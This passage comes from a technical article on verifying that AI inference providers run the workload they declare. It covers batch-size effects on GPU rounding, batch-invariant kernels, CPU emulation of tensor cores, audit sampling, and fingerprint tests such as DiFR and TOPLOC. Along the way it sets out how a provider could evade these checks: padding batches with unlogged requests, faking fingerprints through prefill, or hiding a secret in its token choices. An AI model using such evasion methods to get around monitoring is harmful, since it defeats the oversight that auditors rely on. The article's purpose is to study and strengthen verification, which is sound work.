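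His December 2025 post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, had listed batch size in prefill as undetectable without limiting this to any prompt length, perhaps because most of his prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. The 4,000-token threshold comes from the models and chips he tried, and a wider model or a newer library could change it.

In decode, each request adds one row, so the matrix stays small however long the text is. Cankaya found groups of adjacent batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, that produced identical results for the first request. He attributes the groups to kernels that work best with certain dimensions, so that several batch sizes share a reduction order. For a given sequence length, the groups were the same for every prompt. The groups became rarer as sequences grew, because attention sums over more cached tokens and the way the kernel divides those tokens can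 change again.

Tests by other teams confirm that batching affects the outputs of ordinary engines only some of the time, and that how often depends heavily on the model. *Vosti* compared the logits of the same prompts run alone and in various batches. With vLLM's default settings, 177 of 296 pairs matched exactly for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 70 of 296 for Gemma3-4B. Xin and colleagues changed a request's neighbors, its place in the batch, or how much of its prompt came from the cache. In default vLLM, these changes altered the log-probabilities in 19 of 24 tests with Llama-3.1-70B and in 2 of 23 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. A verifier therefore has to measure how sensitive the declared stack is to such changes before relying on that sensitivity.

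### Whether the neighbors' content matters

In Cankaya's experiments, the words in the other requests in the batch never affected the first request. Karvonen and colleagues describe an exception for mixture-of-experts models, but it arises only when the experts (the parts among which the model distributes tokens) have limited capacity.

Cankaya read the routing code for Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models in Hugging Face Transformers. The code scores the experts for each token, picks the highest-scoring ones and normalizes their weights. These steps use only the token's own scores, so other requests cannot displace it from its chosen experts. If a model's router does limit how many tokens each expert accepts, the verifier would need the whole batch, including the text of every request.

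Besides mixture-of-experts routing, scaling for 8-bit floating-point (FP8) storage can be an exception. Some engines divide intermediate values by a scale factor before storing them in FP8. Xin and colleagues point out that if the engine computes one factor for the whole tensor as it runs, the factor depends on every request in the batch. A large value in one request can then change the rounding in all the others.

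The lengths of the other prompts in a batch can affect a request's output even when their content doesn't. Some software pads every prompt to the length of the longest one in the batch. When Qi and colleagues used this kind of batching and varied only the other requests, the output text matched in just 52.59% of comparisons. In a separate set of 188 queries that asked a model to call a software function, two produced a different call when the batch's shape changed.

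### Eight declared, nine run

Suppose a provider declares batches of 8 but runs batches of 9 and leaves the ninth request out of its log. The verifier picks one of the eight logged answers and recomputes it at batch size 8.

If the engine prefills nine 500-token prompts together instead of eight, the matrix has 4,500 rows instead of 4,000. The prompts are short enough that this may change the reduction order. With 5,000-token prompts, the matrix has 45,000 rows instead of 40,000, and according to Cankaya's findings the results would still match.

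The verifier has many more chances to detect an extra request during decode. At each step, the recorded run had nine rows and the replay has eight. If batch sizes 8 and 9 belong to the same group at the current length, that step doesn't reveal the difference. But the groups change with length, and the sequence grows by one token per step, so a 500-token answer may pass through several lengths at which 8 and 9 belong to different groups. One such step may be enough, because its keys and values stay in the cache and are used to compute every later token. Gond and colleagues note that in their own system, cached values can differ between runs even when the tokens are the same. A fingerprint taken at the end of the answer can therefore reveal a ninth request that was present for only part of it.

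CUDA graphs, the recorded sequences of GPU operations that engines replay during decode, complicate this. *CoRun* explains that an engine records graphs for a limited set of batch sizes and pads smaller batches up to the next recorded size, so 31 tokens run in a graph made for 32. If the provider's engine has graphs for 8 and 16, adding an unlogged request to a declared batch of 8 makes it run as 16, which makes the extra request easier to detect. But a provider that declares a batch of 9 could fill the seven padded rows with unlogged requests without changing the shape of any matrix. The recomputed results would then match the provider's, provided that the attention code also takes its settings from the padded size.

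The method of replay matters as much as the batch. The table assumes that the provider runs ordinary kernels unless it states otherwise.

| Situation | Does replay at batch size 8 reveal the ninth request? |
|---|---|
| Decode replayed step by step on the same GPU model, at lengths where 8 and 9 give different sums | Yes |
| The same, at lengths where 8 and 9 belong to one group | No |
| Prefill of short prompts, same GPU model | Often |
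| Prefill of prompts above about 4,000 tokens | No |
| Decode checked with a single prefill pass | No |
| Decode replayed on an H100 after an original run on an A100 | No |
| Batch-invariant kernels | No |
| Ninth request run in a pass of its own | No |

Two of the negative answers come from Cankaya's comparisons of right and wrong batch sizes. When he checked decode outputs with a prefill pass on the same A100s, a wrong batch size gave 0.98 times the distance of the right one, so the check could not detect it. Karvonen and colleagues use a single prefill pass to reduce the compute needed for replay, so their replay provides no evidence about batch size. In comparisons between A100 and H100, Cankaya tried nine batch sizes from 1 to 17 and got a ratio of 1.03 for decode. The ratio for prefill was 1.08, but those prompts had 10,000 tokens, a length at which batch size has no detectable effect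 even on the same chip.

### What the log has to contain

With continuous batching, requests join and leave between forward passes, so the provider can't declare one batch size for a whole answer. Cankaya asks for the batch size at each forward pass, given as one integer. A 500-token answer needs about 500 small integers, roughly a kilobyte, and all the requests in the batch can share them.

With the log, the verifier doesn't have to search for the batch size used at each step. Suppose the batch size varied between 8 and 16 and the provider recorded log-probabilities at every step. Without the log, the verifier could try all nine sizes at each step and continue from one that reproduces the recorded values, which takes up to 4,500 passes for 500 tokens. If the provider recorded only one fingerprint at the end, there would be 9^500 possible sequences of batch sizes to try.

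One integer is enough only when the engine keeps prefill and decode apart and nothing else about the batch varies. From the effects that Cankaya and the other groups describe, a fuller log would contain:

- the number of requests in every pass
- for a pass that mixes the two phases, which entries were in prefill and which in decode, and the length of each
- where the engine cut long prompts into chunks, and how many tokens it took from the cache
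- the padded size, if the engine pads batches or prompts
- the request's row in the batch, if any kernel treats rows differently
- the complete contents of the batch, if experts have capacity limits or a scale factor spans several requests.

*CoRun* and Gond et al. both found that most standard kernels are position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result in any row of the batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same. The exceptions in *CoRun* are the ring all-reduce, a common method of adding up results across GPUs, and attention that splits the cached tokens among cores.

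Cankaya suggests that the provider could record whole batches instead of single sequences. This covers most of the list at once, but it gives the verifier the text of every request in the batch, including those it didn't choose to check.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Batch-invariant kernels make most of this record unnecessary. In 2025, Thinking Machines described how to build them for the three operations that contain long sums.

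Normalization is the simplest operation to make independent of batch size. A single core sums each row, even when there are fewer rows than cores and some cores are left idle. For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses one tile size and one instruction for all shapes and never splits a sum among cores. This wastes computation on small batches. If the instruction handles 256 rows and the batch has 32, most of the computation is wasted.

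Attention needs a different solution because a long cache has to be split among cores to be processed quickly. An ordinary kernel sets the number of pieces based on how much other work there is, while the invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece. With 1,000 cached tokens and a piece size of 256, the invariant kernel makes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. The boundaries stay at tokens 256, 512 and 768 whatever else is in the batch.

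The kernel also has to treat cached and new tokens as one sequence. Otherwise, the way it groups tokens into blocks would depend on how much of the text was in the cache. Suppose it works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Handled separately, the cached tokens take three blocks and the new ones take two, but all 128 tokens together take only four.

Thinking Machines used these kernels to rerun the Feynman prompt, which had earlier produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, with the most common appearing 78 times. This time, all 1,000 answers were identical.

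Estimates of how much batch invariance slows inference vary widely. Cankaya's paper gives a throughput loss of about 20%, but in Thinking Machines' article that figure is for matrix multiplication alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports much lower overhead in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model. DeepSeek uses two attention kernels for decode, which together keep the overhead there "negligible", and replaces cuBLAS because that library cannot provide batch invariance.

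| Source | What it compared | Cost of batch invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Matrix multiplication alone | About 20% slower |
| Thinking Machines | 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B in vLLM, one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Gond and colleagues | Peak speed of one matrix multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B | 63% slower |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode | 24 to 36% less throughput |
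| *CoRun* | Throughput of three large models | Up to 74% less |
| Xin and colleagues | Time per output token in SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long |
| Xin and colleagues | Time per output token in vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek's own kernels | "Minimal" |

SGLang is another open-source inference engine. The comparisons use different models, hardware and loads, which explains part of the spread. The largest slowdowns that Xin and colleagues measured came from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them, so waiting time inflated the ratios. DeepSeek was assessing its own work, but Xin and colleagues also reduced the slowdown. Their system, Detent, keeps fast kernels that are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. The engine chooses those settings using a few values that depend on the batch,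 and Detent replaces these values with constants. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engines.

### Other routes to the same result

LLM-42, a system from Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research, avoids special kernels for most of the work. It first decodes with ordinary kernels in whatever batch is running, then runs the most recent tokens, typically 32 to 64, through a second pass whose shape is always the same. If the second pass picks the same tokens, the engine releases them to the customer. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the second pass's choice, and decodes again from there. LLM-42 also overwrites the cached keys and values with those from the second pass, so that nothing from the first pass carries over.

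This works because rounding seldom changes a token. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and even when every request required reproducible output, the engine recomputed at most 11% of the tokens. Requests that don't need reproducible output skip the second pass. When one request in eleven needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows the whole batch. However, Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and found that its median response time was four to five times Detent's when every request needed reproducible output.

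*CoRun* controls the batch shape instead, by prefilling each prompt alone and padding every decode batch to the maximum size, 256 in its tests. Qi and colleagues fix the batch size and the padded prompt length, so the other requests in a batch can change without affecting a given request's output. Their guarantee does not cover other batch sizes, so changing the batch size could still alter the outputs.

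### The current modes in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang both offer batch invariance as an option that is off by default, and vLLM's version is still in beta. SGLang's developers built theirs on Thinking Machines' work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* includes a self-test that runs the same prompt at different batch sizes and should find only one distinct output.

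The batch-invariant modes in vLLM and SGLang work well on some models and not on others. In *Vosti*'s tests with Llama-3.1-8B, each engine's outputs matched in all 296 batch comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, vLLM's outputs matched in 193 or 242, depending on the attention code, and SGLang's in 206 or 256. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so this doesn't contradict vLLM's documentation. But an honest provider that declares "batch-invariant mode" for an unlisted model may still fail an exact replay.

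Sampling can also make outputs depend on the batch, even in a deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues ran SGLang's deterministic mode with fixed seeds, and the answers changed in all 20 tests in which one other request in the batch used a different sampling method. The answers stayed the same when every request used the same method.

### What invariance takes away

For most customers and researchers, the only drawback of batch invariance is its overhead. They can rerun a request alone and expect the same bits without asking the provider how busy it was. Providers also have reasons to want it. For example, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, and it can fail if the serving engine and the training software round differently. In one run by Xin and colleagues, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard kernels, whereas a run with Detent stayed stable.

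Making outputs independent of batch size removes evidence that an inspector could use to detect unlogged requests. With batch-invariant kernels, eight logged requests produce the same answers whether the batch held eight requests or eighty. LLM-42 has the same effect because a fixed-shape pass produces both the released tokens and the cache. In *CoRun*, a provider could put unlogged requests into the padding.

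Cankaya proposes requiring kernels whose results depend on the properties that matter to an agreement. If applied to batch size, this requirement would forbid the modes just described.

Ordinary kernels would satisfy such a rule only in part. Their outputs give no evidence about long prompts in prefill, and in decode they don't distinguish between batch sizes within certain groups. Since those groups are the same for every prompt of a given length, a provider could map them in advance and add a ninth request only at lengths where the outputs wouldn't reveal it. The verifier could make the same map to learn which records are worth checking, but the other records would remain uninformative.

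A kernel designed for the purpose might do better, for example by using the batch size to determine where to divide each sum. In the row 1230, 4, 4, 4, dividing after the first or second number gives 1240, and dividing after the third gives 1230. Two of the three positions give the same result here, but a model computes millions of sums, and two batch sizes would rarely give the same results for all of them. Cankaya's paper doesn't specify such a kernel, and how fast one would run is unknown.

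A more serious objection, which applies to both kinds of kernel, is that a provider could run nine rows with the settings for eight, and the eight logged answers would match the replay in every bit. The ninth row affects the sums for the first eight only through the settings that the software picks after counting the rows, and a provider that controls the software can change the count. Detent already does something close to this for honest reasons. It holds the settings constant while the batch changes, which increases the time per token by a few percent to 17%. Xin and colleagues replaced some of the standard kernels to do this, so their results don't prove that it would work with every kernel a treaty might require. But tiles are often larger than the batch, and a ninth row fits into the space that eight rows leave empty.

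The rule would therefore work against a provider that runs unmodified software but overfills its batches. A covert adversary could defeat it by editing a few lines of the engine, and the verifier would have to find that edit by examining the software itself.

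## Emulating the provider's hardware, and how many records to check

A verifier that doesn't own the provider's model of GPU can predict that GPU's outputs exactly, because each rounding step follows a fixed rule that an ordinary processor (CPU) can imitate, though much more slowly. Cankaya wrote an emulator in C and Python that does this for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The emulator runs entirely on a CPU and has profiles for several generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

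### How a tensor core adds

NVIDIA doesn't document how its tensor cores round, so Cankaya took the rules from two groups that had worked them out by experiment. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the matrix circuits of eight NVIDIA and two AMD architectures. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) models eleven NVIDIA GPUs.

To find the order in which hardware adds the terms of a sum, Xie and colleagues made one term a huge number, another its negative, and all the others the same tiny number. A tiny number disappears if the hardware adds it to a total that still contains a huge one, but it still counts if the two huge numbers have already canceled. The output therefore shows how many terms were added after the cancellation. Repeating the test with the huge numbers in other positions reveals the whole order.

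Tests like these showed how the A100's tensor core adds a group of eight products to the running total:

1. The circuit multiplies the eight pairs without rounding.
2. It shifts all nine numbers to line up with the largest exponent among them.
3. It cuts off every digit outside a fixed window, which is 26 bits wide.
4. It adds what remains as integers, so the order within the group doesn't matter.
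5. It cuts the total down to FP32.

Suppose the three-digit decimal format from the earlier examples had a four-digit window. The numbers 1230, 4, 4 and 4 line up as 123.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 tens. They add up to 124.2 tens, which the circuit cuts to 124 tens, or 1240. With a three-digit window, the circuit would drop the 4s before the addition and the result would be 1230. Real chips also differ in window width. Beyond FP32 precision, the V100 keeps no extra bits, the A100 keeps one and the H100 keeps two. The H100 also adds sixteen products at a time instead of eight.

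It is easy to get such a model almost right. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an earlier published model of the A100 gave the wrong answer for 9.6% of random BF16 inputs. Its main omission was that the tensor core doesn't normalize a product before adding it. The leading part of a floating-point number is normally between 1 and 2, but 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, and the tensor core leaves it that way. As a result, 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 × 2.25 can give different totals when very small terms are added to them. After Khattak and Mikaitis corrected this, a GitHub user reported another mismatch, among extremely small numbers. Their final models agreed with the hardware in every test, with ten million random inputs in most settings and 100 million in one.

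That is good evidence but not a proof, since even sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers have about 10^77 possible values. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) found the same groups of eight and sixteen with their own tests in *Hawkeye*. Their CPU version matched the GPUs on 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices.

To predict a GPU's output, an emulator has to model more than the tensor cores. According to Khattak and Mikaitis, the L40S's tensor cores treat 16-bit numbers exactly as the A100's do. Yet when Cankaya ran the same 16-bit model and prompt on both GPUs, the hidden states differed. The difference must have come from something else that the emulator also has to reproduce, such as the kernels the software chose for each chip or the chips' approximations of functions like exponentials.

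### From one multiplication to a whole layer

GPUs compute exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots in separate circuits that use built-in tables. Cankaya found that the same input always gives the same result, but the result can be off by up to two units in the last digit. He ran the instructions on a GPU over their possible inputs and saved the results in tables, rather than trying to work out the formula. A verifier can then look up the results without the GPU. The table for exponentials covers every 32-bit input and takes up 4 GB.

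The emulator must also add the terms of a long sum in exactly the same order as the kernel. The kernel feeds the tensor core one group of products at a time, along with the running total. The total takes part in step 2, so its size helps determine which digits of the next group are kept. Adding the same groups in a different order can therefore change the result.

At the end of each matrix multiplication, the kernel rounds its FP32 total to BF16 and writes it to memory for the next kernel to read. The emulator rounds at the same points because keeping the FP32 total, though more accurate, would make its results differ from the GPU's.

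Attention took the most work to emulate. FlashAttention-2, the attention code that Cankaya emulated, processes the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps track of the highest score so far. When a new block raises the maximum from *m* to *m′*, the code multiplies everything it has accumulated by 2^(*m* − *m′*). If the maximum goes from 5 to 7, for example, the old total shrinks to a quarter. The emulator repeats each rescaling using the table of exponentials. It also has to match NVIDIA's compiler, which merges one of these multiplications with the addition that follows, so the result is rounded once instead of twice.

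Some of the remaining details depend on software versions. The order of the sums in the normalization step changes between versions of PyTorch. The sines and cosines that encode each token's position come from NVIDIA's math library, which gives slightly different values from the standard library on a CPU.

### Finding out which kernel cuBLAS uses

Cankaya first built the emulator to match CUTLASS, because its source code is public. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source but has an interface that returns the kernel it would use for a given matrix shape, number format and memory layout. Cankaya queried this interface for the shapes that occur in the model, saved the results in a catalogue, and then assigned each kernel to one of four ways of ordering the sum. Building the catalogue takes minutes for each GPU model, and a catalogue of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up only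 megabytes.

In the running example, the verifier can look up the entries for sixteen and twenty rows. If both give the same order for every matrix in the model, only the attention code might still reveal the extra four requests.

### How well the predictions matched

Cankaya compared the emulator's intermediate values with those from real GPUs. Each layer of the model has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

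| Part of Qwen3-4B | GPU and kernels | Values that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | A100, L40, L40S and H100 with CUTLASS | None |
| Attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | None of 71 million |
| Whole model, all 36 layers | A100 | None |
| Tests at 100 to 4,000 tokens | A100 and L40S with cuBLAS | None |
| Tests at 250 to 4,000 tokens | H100 with cuBLAS | None |
| Test at 100 tokens | H100 with cuBLAS | 37.9% in one matrix multiplication |

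For the feed-forward block on the A100, the longest test had 8,000 tokens and compared about 370 million values. The FP32 totals matched even before they were rounded to BF16.

The distinction between CUTLASS and cuBLAS matters most for the L40, where the two libraries disagree on up to 71% of the values in one multiplication at 256 tokens, even more than at 8,000. The emulator's perfect score on the L40 therefore applies to a provider that uses CUTLASS. Cankaya reports that the emulator matches cuBLAS for the L40S but not for the L40, so a verifier can't yet assume it will match a provider running ordinary PyTorch on an L40.

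### Batched decode and other gaps

The reported tests don't include batched decode. The number of values in each comparison equals the number of tokens times the layer width, which is what a single sequence in prefill produces. The lack of decode tests is a serious gap for anyone looking for unlogged requests, because decode outputs carry the most evidence about batch size. Nothing suggests that decode is impossible to emulate, but it uses different matrix shapes and often different attention kernels, and Cankaya has not shown that the emulator predicts their results.

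The related failure on the H100 occurred at 100 tokens, where cuBLAS used a kernel from the proprietary nvjet family, whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out. He describes this as an edge case that disappears in longer sequences, which is true for prefill. In decode, however, a batch of sixteen always gives a matrix with sixteen rows, however long the sequence. That is well below the 100 at which the emulator failed, so an H100 may well use nvjet kernels throughout decode.

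Three months later, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that outsiders can work out these kernels. The cuBLAS interface names an algorithm but omits some of the details that determine the bits. They recovered the missing details by moving a huge number and its negative through different positions in the sum, as Xie and colleagues had done inside the tensor core. For example, they found that cuBLAS split one 576-term sum into three parts of 192. They then wrote their own kernels with the same order of addition and compared them with cuBLAS on about 650,000 matrix shapes on the H100, in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The results were identical except in 0.18% of the comparisons, where cuBLAS itself was wrong.

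The errors came from a bug in an nvjet kernel, which sometimes leaves the last few terms out of a very long sum. An emulator that added all the terms would get the correct sum and so wrongly fail an honest provider. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication never reaches the faulty code. Yang and colleagues run their kernels on GPUs and treat attention only in theory, so building a CPU emulator of H100 decode would still take some work.

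Mixture-of-experts models are another gap, which matters because most of the largest models are of this type. Cankaya found no operation in Qwen3's version that his emulator lacks. Each expert is a feed-forward block like those he had already emulated, and Hugging Face Transformers adds the experts' outputs in a fixed order. But vLLM runs the experts in a single fused kernel, and a verifier would have to work out that kernel's order of addition too.

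All of the emulation was on NVIDIA chips. Xie and colleagues have modeled two generations of AMD chips, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) adds tests on chips from the MI100 to the MI300X. AMD's circuits behave differently from NVIDIA's. For example, one AMD generation adds 16-bit products in pairs within groups of four and replaces the very smallest numbers with zero. Cankaya expects his approach to carry over to AMD, but someone would have to repeat the work for AMD's kernels, attention code and exponentials.

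### How many records to check

Recomputing everything would cost at least as much as running the service, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the provider's records is false. A record picked at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier picks *k* records independently, they are all honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

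P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false and the verifier checks 3,200, the chance that it misses all the false ones is 0.999^3200, or about 4%. If the provider is still cheating at the same rate the next day and the verifier checks a fresh sample of the same size, the chance that it misses the cheating on both days is about 0.2%.

The total number of records does not appear in the formula. As long as it is much larger than the sample, 3,200 checks are as informative for a service with a million requests a day as for one with a billion. The share of false records matters a great deal:

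| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 96% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 27% |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | 3% |

### What the checks cost

Cankaya's estimate of the cost assumes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. For the length of a request, he uses averages from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models: 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of response. The calculation then goes as follows:

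- 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens contain 19.2 million tokens.
- At 200 billion operations per token, that makes 3.8 × 10^18 operations, or 3.8 EFLOP.
- Spread over a day, this is 44 trillion operations per second.
- A large server CPU, the AMD EPYC 9965, has a peak speed of about 27 trillion operations per second. At 60% of that, the job takes about three CPUs.
- Imitating the GPU's rounding is slower than ordinary arithmetic. Cankaya allows at least a factor of ten for this, which brings the total to about 30 CPUs.

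Recomputing the sample would take about one part in 100,000 of the computation needed to process OpenRouter's traffic, which is about two trillion tokens a day.

Cankaya also gives a pessimistic estimate of 275 CPUs, before the tenfold allowance, for ten times as many requests with 100,000 tokens in each. That figure corresponds to CPUs running at peak speed. At 60% of peak, the number would be about 460, or 4,600 with the allowance. The operation count also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For a model with 4,096 values per token, that part exceeds the feed-forward computation at around 12,000 tokens, so at 100,000 tokens the total computation could be several times higher than the count.

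The factor of ten is the least certain number in the estimate, because Cankaya gives no running times for his emulator. The closest measurement comes from Badash and colleagues, whose program took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. That is 2.7 billion operations per second, while Cankaya's estimate requires about 1.6 trillion from each CPU, or 600 times as many. Part of the gap comes from the hardware, since the EPYC has 192 cores and the M4 Pro is a chip for personal computers. Badash and colleagues also describe their program as an unoptimized baseline. At the speed they measured, the daily sample would need about 16,000 of the Apple chips. A well-optimized emulator might be able to process it on thirty server CPUs, but nobody has demonstrated this yet.

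There may be ways to do this with less computation. Badash and colleagues suggest running the emulation on GPUs with integer arithmetic. A verifier might also use a GPU whose tensor cores round the same way as the provider's. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the newer B200 handles 16-bit numbers exactly as the H100 does. With kernels like those of Yang and colleagues, which fix the order of addition, a B200 could perhaps reproduce an H100's matrix multiplications at full speed. Yang and colleagues designed their description of a kernel to hold across machines, but have not tested whether it does. The verifier would also have to make sure that exponentials and the other approximated functions gave the same results.

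### What the formula assumes

The provider must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, for example by handing over cryptographic hashes of them. Otherwise, it could wait for the list, rerun those requests with the declared software and batching, and submit the new results, and the verifier would have no chance of detecting the change however many records it checked.

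The formula also assumes that the verifier recognizes every false record it checks, but some false records match the recomputed outputs, for example when a batch of eight requests and a batch of nine give the same sums. If only half of the false records produce a mismatch, the share of records that are detectably false falls from 0.1% to 0.05% in the example, and 3,200 checks catch the provider 80% of the time instead of 96%. If the provider adds unlogged requests only where they don't change the outputs, such as in the prefill of very long prompts, no number of checks will find them.

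Honest records also have to pass. If one record in a thousand is false, the verifier can expect to find about three in a sample of 3,200. If honest records also fail once in a thousand, perhaps because the provider didn't log when it reused cached text, there will be about three false alarms as well. A mistake in the emulator would also cause false alarms. The verifier can check for one by rerunning the disputed record on a real GPU of the declared type, and it needs access to only a few of these GPUs.

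Finally, the picks have to be independent, and in Cankaya's cost estimate they may not be. His 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64. If the provider secretly adds a request to a batch, all the logged requests in that batch become false. The verifier has then made only 50 independent picks, so its chance of catching a provider that does this to one batch in a thousand is about 5%.

The verifier can avoid this problem by taking each request from a different batch. On a real GPU, this takes much more computation, because the verifier has to fill the other 63 places in each batch with dummy requests to get the right matrix shapes. An emulator can skip most of that work. In ordinary kernels, the other requests affect a request's sums only through the shape of the batch, so the emulator can add numbers in the order used for 64 rows while computing only one. In principle, it could check 3,200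 requests, each from a different batch, with about the same amount of arithmetic as in Cankaya's estimate.

### A change to the whole service or to a few requests

If a provider changes something that affects every request, every record is false and a single exact check can expose it. A provider that declares 16-bit weights but serves 4-bit ones will fail on the first request the verifier recomputes, as will one that uses an undeclared kernel that gives different bits on every request. The four extra requests in every batch of sixteen are nearly as easy to find, provided the verifier can recompute decode and picks a long enough response. Even a very slow emulator is good enough for changes like these, because it only has to process a handful of requests.

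If a provider switches to the smaller weights only when it is busy, for a tenth of its requests, 29 checks leave it about a 5% chance of escaping detection. That is still a small sample, and the amount of recomputation becomes a problem only when the provider cheats rarely.

OpenRouter's daily traffic amounts to roughly 330 million requests of average length. A provider of that size could falsify 3,300 of them with only a 3% chance of being caught by a daily sample of 3,200. How much this matters depends on what the provider gains from each one. So few unlogged requests would be of little use for running a large hidden workload, and a customer would hardly notice a cheaper model in one answer out of 100,000. But a single answer might be enough for a provider trying to smuggle out a short secret, such as a password, in its choice of output tokens.

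## Tests that allow for numerical noise

Customers of a commercial service rarely get the records needed for an exact comparison, so they usually have to use a tolerance test. The main example is DiFR ("divergence from reference"), which Karvonen and colleagues released in November 2025 and later presented at ICML 2026.

DiFR tests the hypothesis that the provider followed its declaration. The verifier rejects that hypothesis if the average disagreement over a sample of tokens exceeds a threshold. It can wrongly flag an honest provider (a false alarm) or pass a dishonest one (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A larger sample can reduce both, because chance differences between tokens average out.

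### Scoring the tokens

Token-DiFR needs only the text and the sampling seed. Using teacher forcing and the same sampling noise *g*, the verifier finds the token it would have picked, *v*, and compares it with the one the provider recorded, *r*:

margin = [logit(*v*) + *T* × *g*(*v*)] − [logit(*r*) + *T* × *g*(*r*)].

All the logits in the formula are the verifier's own. If both sides picked the same token, the margin is zero.

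Suppose the temperature is 1, the verifier's logits for two tokens are 2.00 and 1.95, and the seed gives noise of 0.10 and 0.14. Adding the noise gives scores of 2.10 and 2.09, so the verifier picks the first token. The provider's GPU rounded differently and computed logits of 1.99 and 1.96. With the same noise, its scores are 2.09 and 2.10, so it picks the second token. On the verifier's machine, the margin between the two tokens is 2.10 − 2.09 = 0.01, which rounding easily explains. If the provider had recorded a token that scores 0.60 on the verifier's machine, the margin would be 1.50, and rounding would be an unlikely cause.

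A margin can also be infinite if the verifier's sampling filters exclude the token the provider recorded. Engines often use these filters to remove unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping only the *k* tokens with the highest logits (top-k) or only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p* (top-p). DiFR therefore caps every margin, which also stops a few outliers from dominating the average.

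The test needs no seed at temperature zero, but a provider could run the declared model only for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Karvonen and colleagues stress in the ICML version that a shared seed lets a verifier check any logged request later, at any temperature. A fixed seed also leaves a provider little room to hide messages in its choice of tokens.

### Scoring the internal values

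When both sides pick the same token, the margin is zero even if their logits differ. Activation-DiFR avoids this loss of information by comparing the model's internal values (activations). The provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same *k* orthogonal directions, and each computes the dot product of its activations with every direction. The resulting *k* numbers are the activation fingerprint, and the score is the L2 distance between the two fingerprints.

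In a simplified example, a model has only four internal values, and its fingerprint is computed using two directions, (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If the provider's values are 2, −1, 0 and 3, the fingerprint is (2, 0). If the verifier gets 2.1, −1, 0 and 2.9, the fingerprint is (2, 0.1). The fingerprints are 0.1 apart, and the full lists are 0.14 apart. With enough random directions, the ratio of these distances stays roughly the same for any pair of lists (the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma), so the verifier can compare a few numbers instead of thousands.

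*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) had earlier selected some of the values instead of mixing them. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values from the last layer. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, which often result from two large numbers nearly canceling. At the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers, exponents matched on replay in 99.5% of cases for the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 values.

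Storing 128 positions and their values directly would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead stores the 128 coefficients of a polynomial that gives the correct value at each position, which takes 258 bytes in total. The verifier finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. At positions the provider also chose, the polynomial returns the provider's value. At other positions, it returns an arbitrary number, which usually counts as a mismatch.

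For 16-bit models, TOPLOC rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average or more than 8 at the median. When Ong and colleagues secretly added instructions to prompts, such as one to always praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed in every case.

Ong and colleagues describe a provider that writes the answer with a small model, then runs the large declared model over the finished text in a prefill pass to obtain matching fingerprints. Prefill is much cheaper than decode, so the provider would still save money. Karvonen and colleagues' argument that a provider gains nothing by faking fingerprints, because it would have to run the correct model anyway, therefore seems too strong. Token-DiFR guards against this substitution because it also checks the choice of tokens.

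### How many tokens the tests need

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B), each in nine configurations. The reference configuration ran vLLM on a single H200 with 16-bit weights at temperature 1. Four others were legitimate variations: four H200s sharing each matrix, one A100, four A100s, and Hugging Face Transformers on an H200. The remaining four each had one deliberate fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit (FP8) key-value cache, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed.

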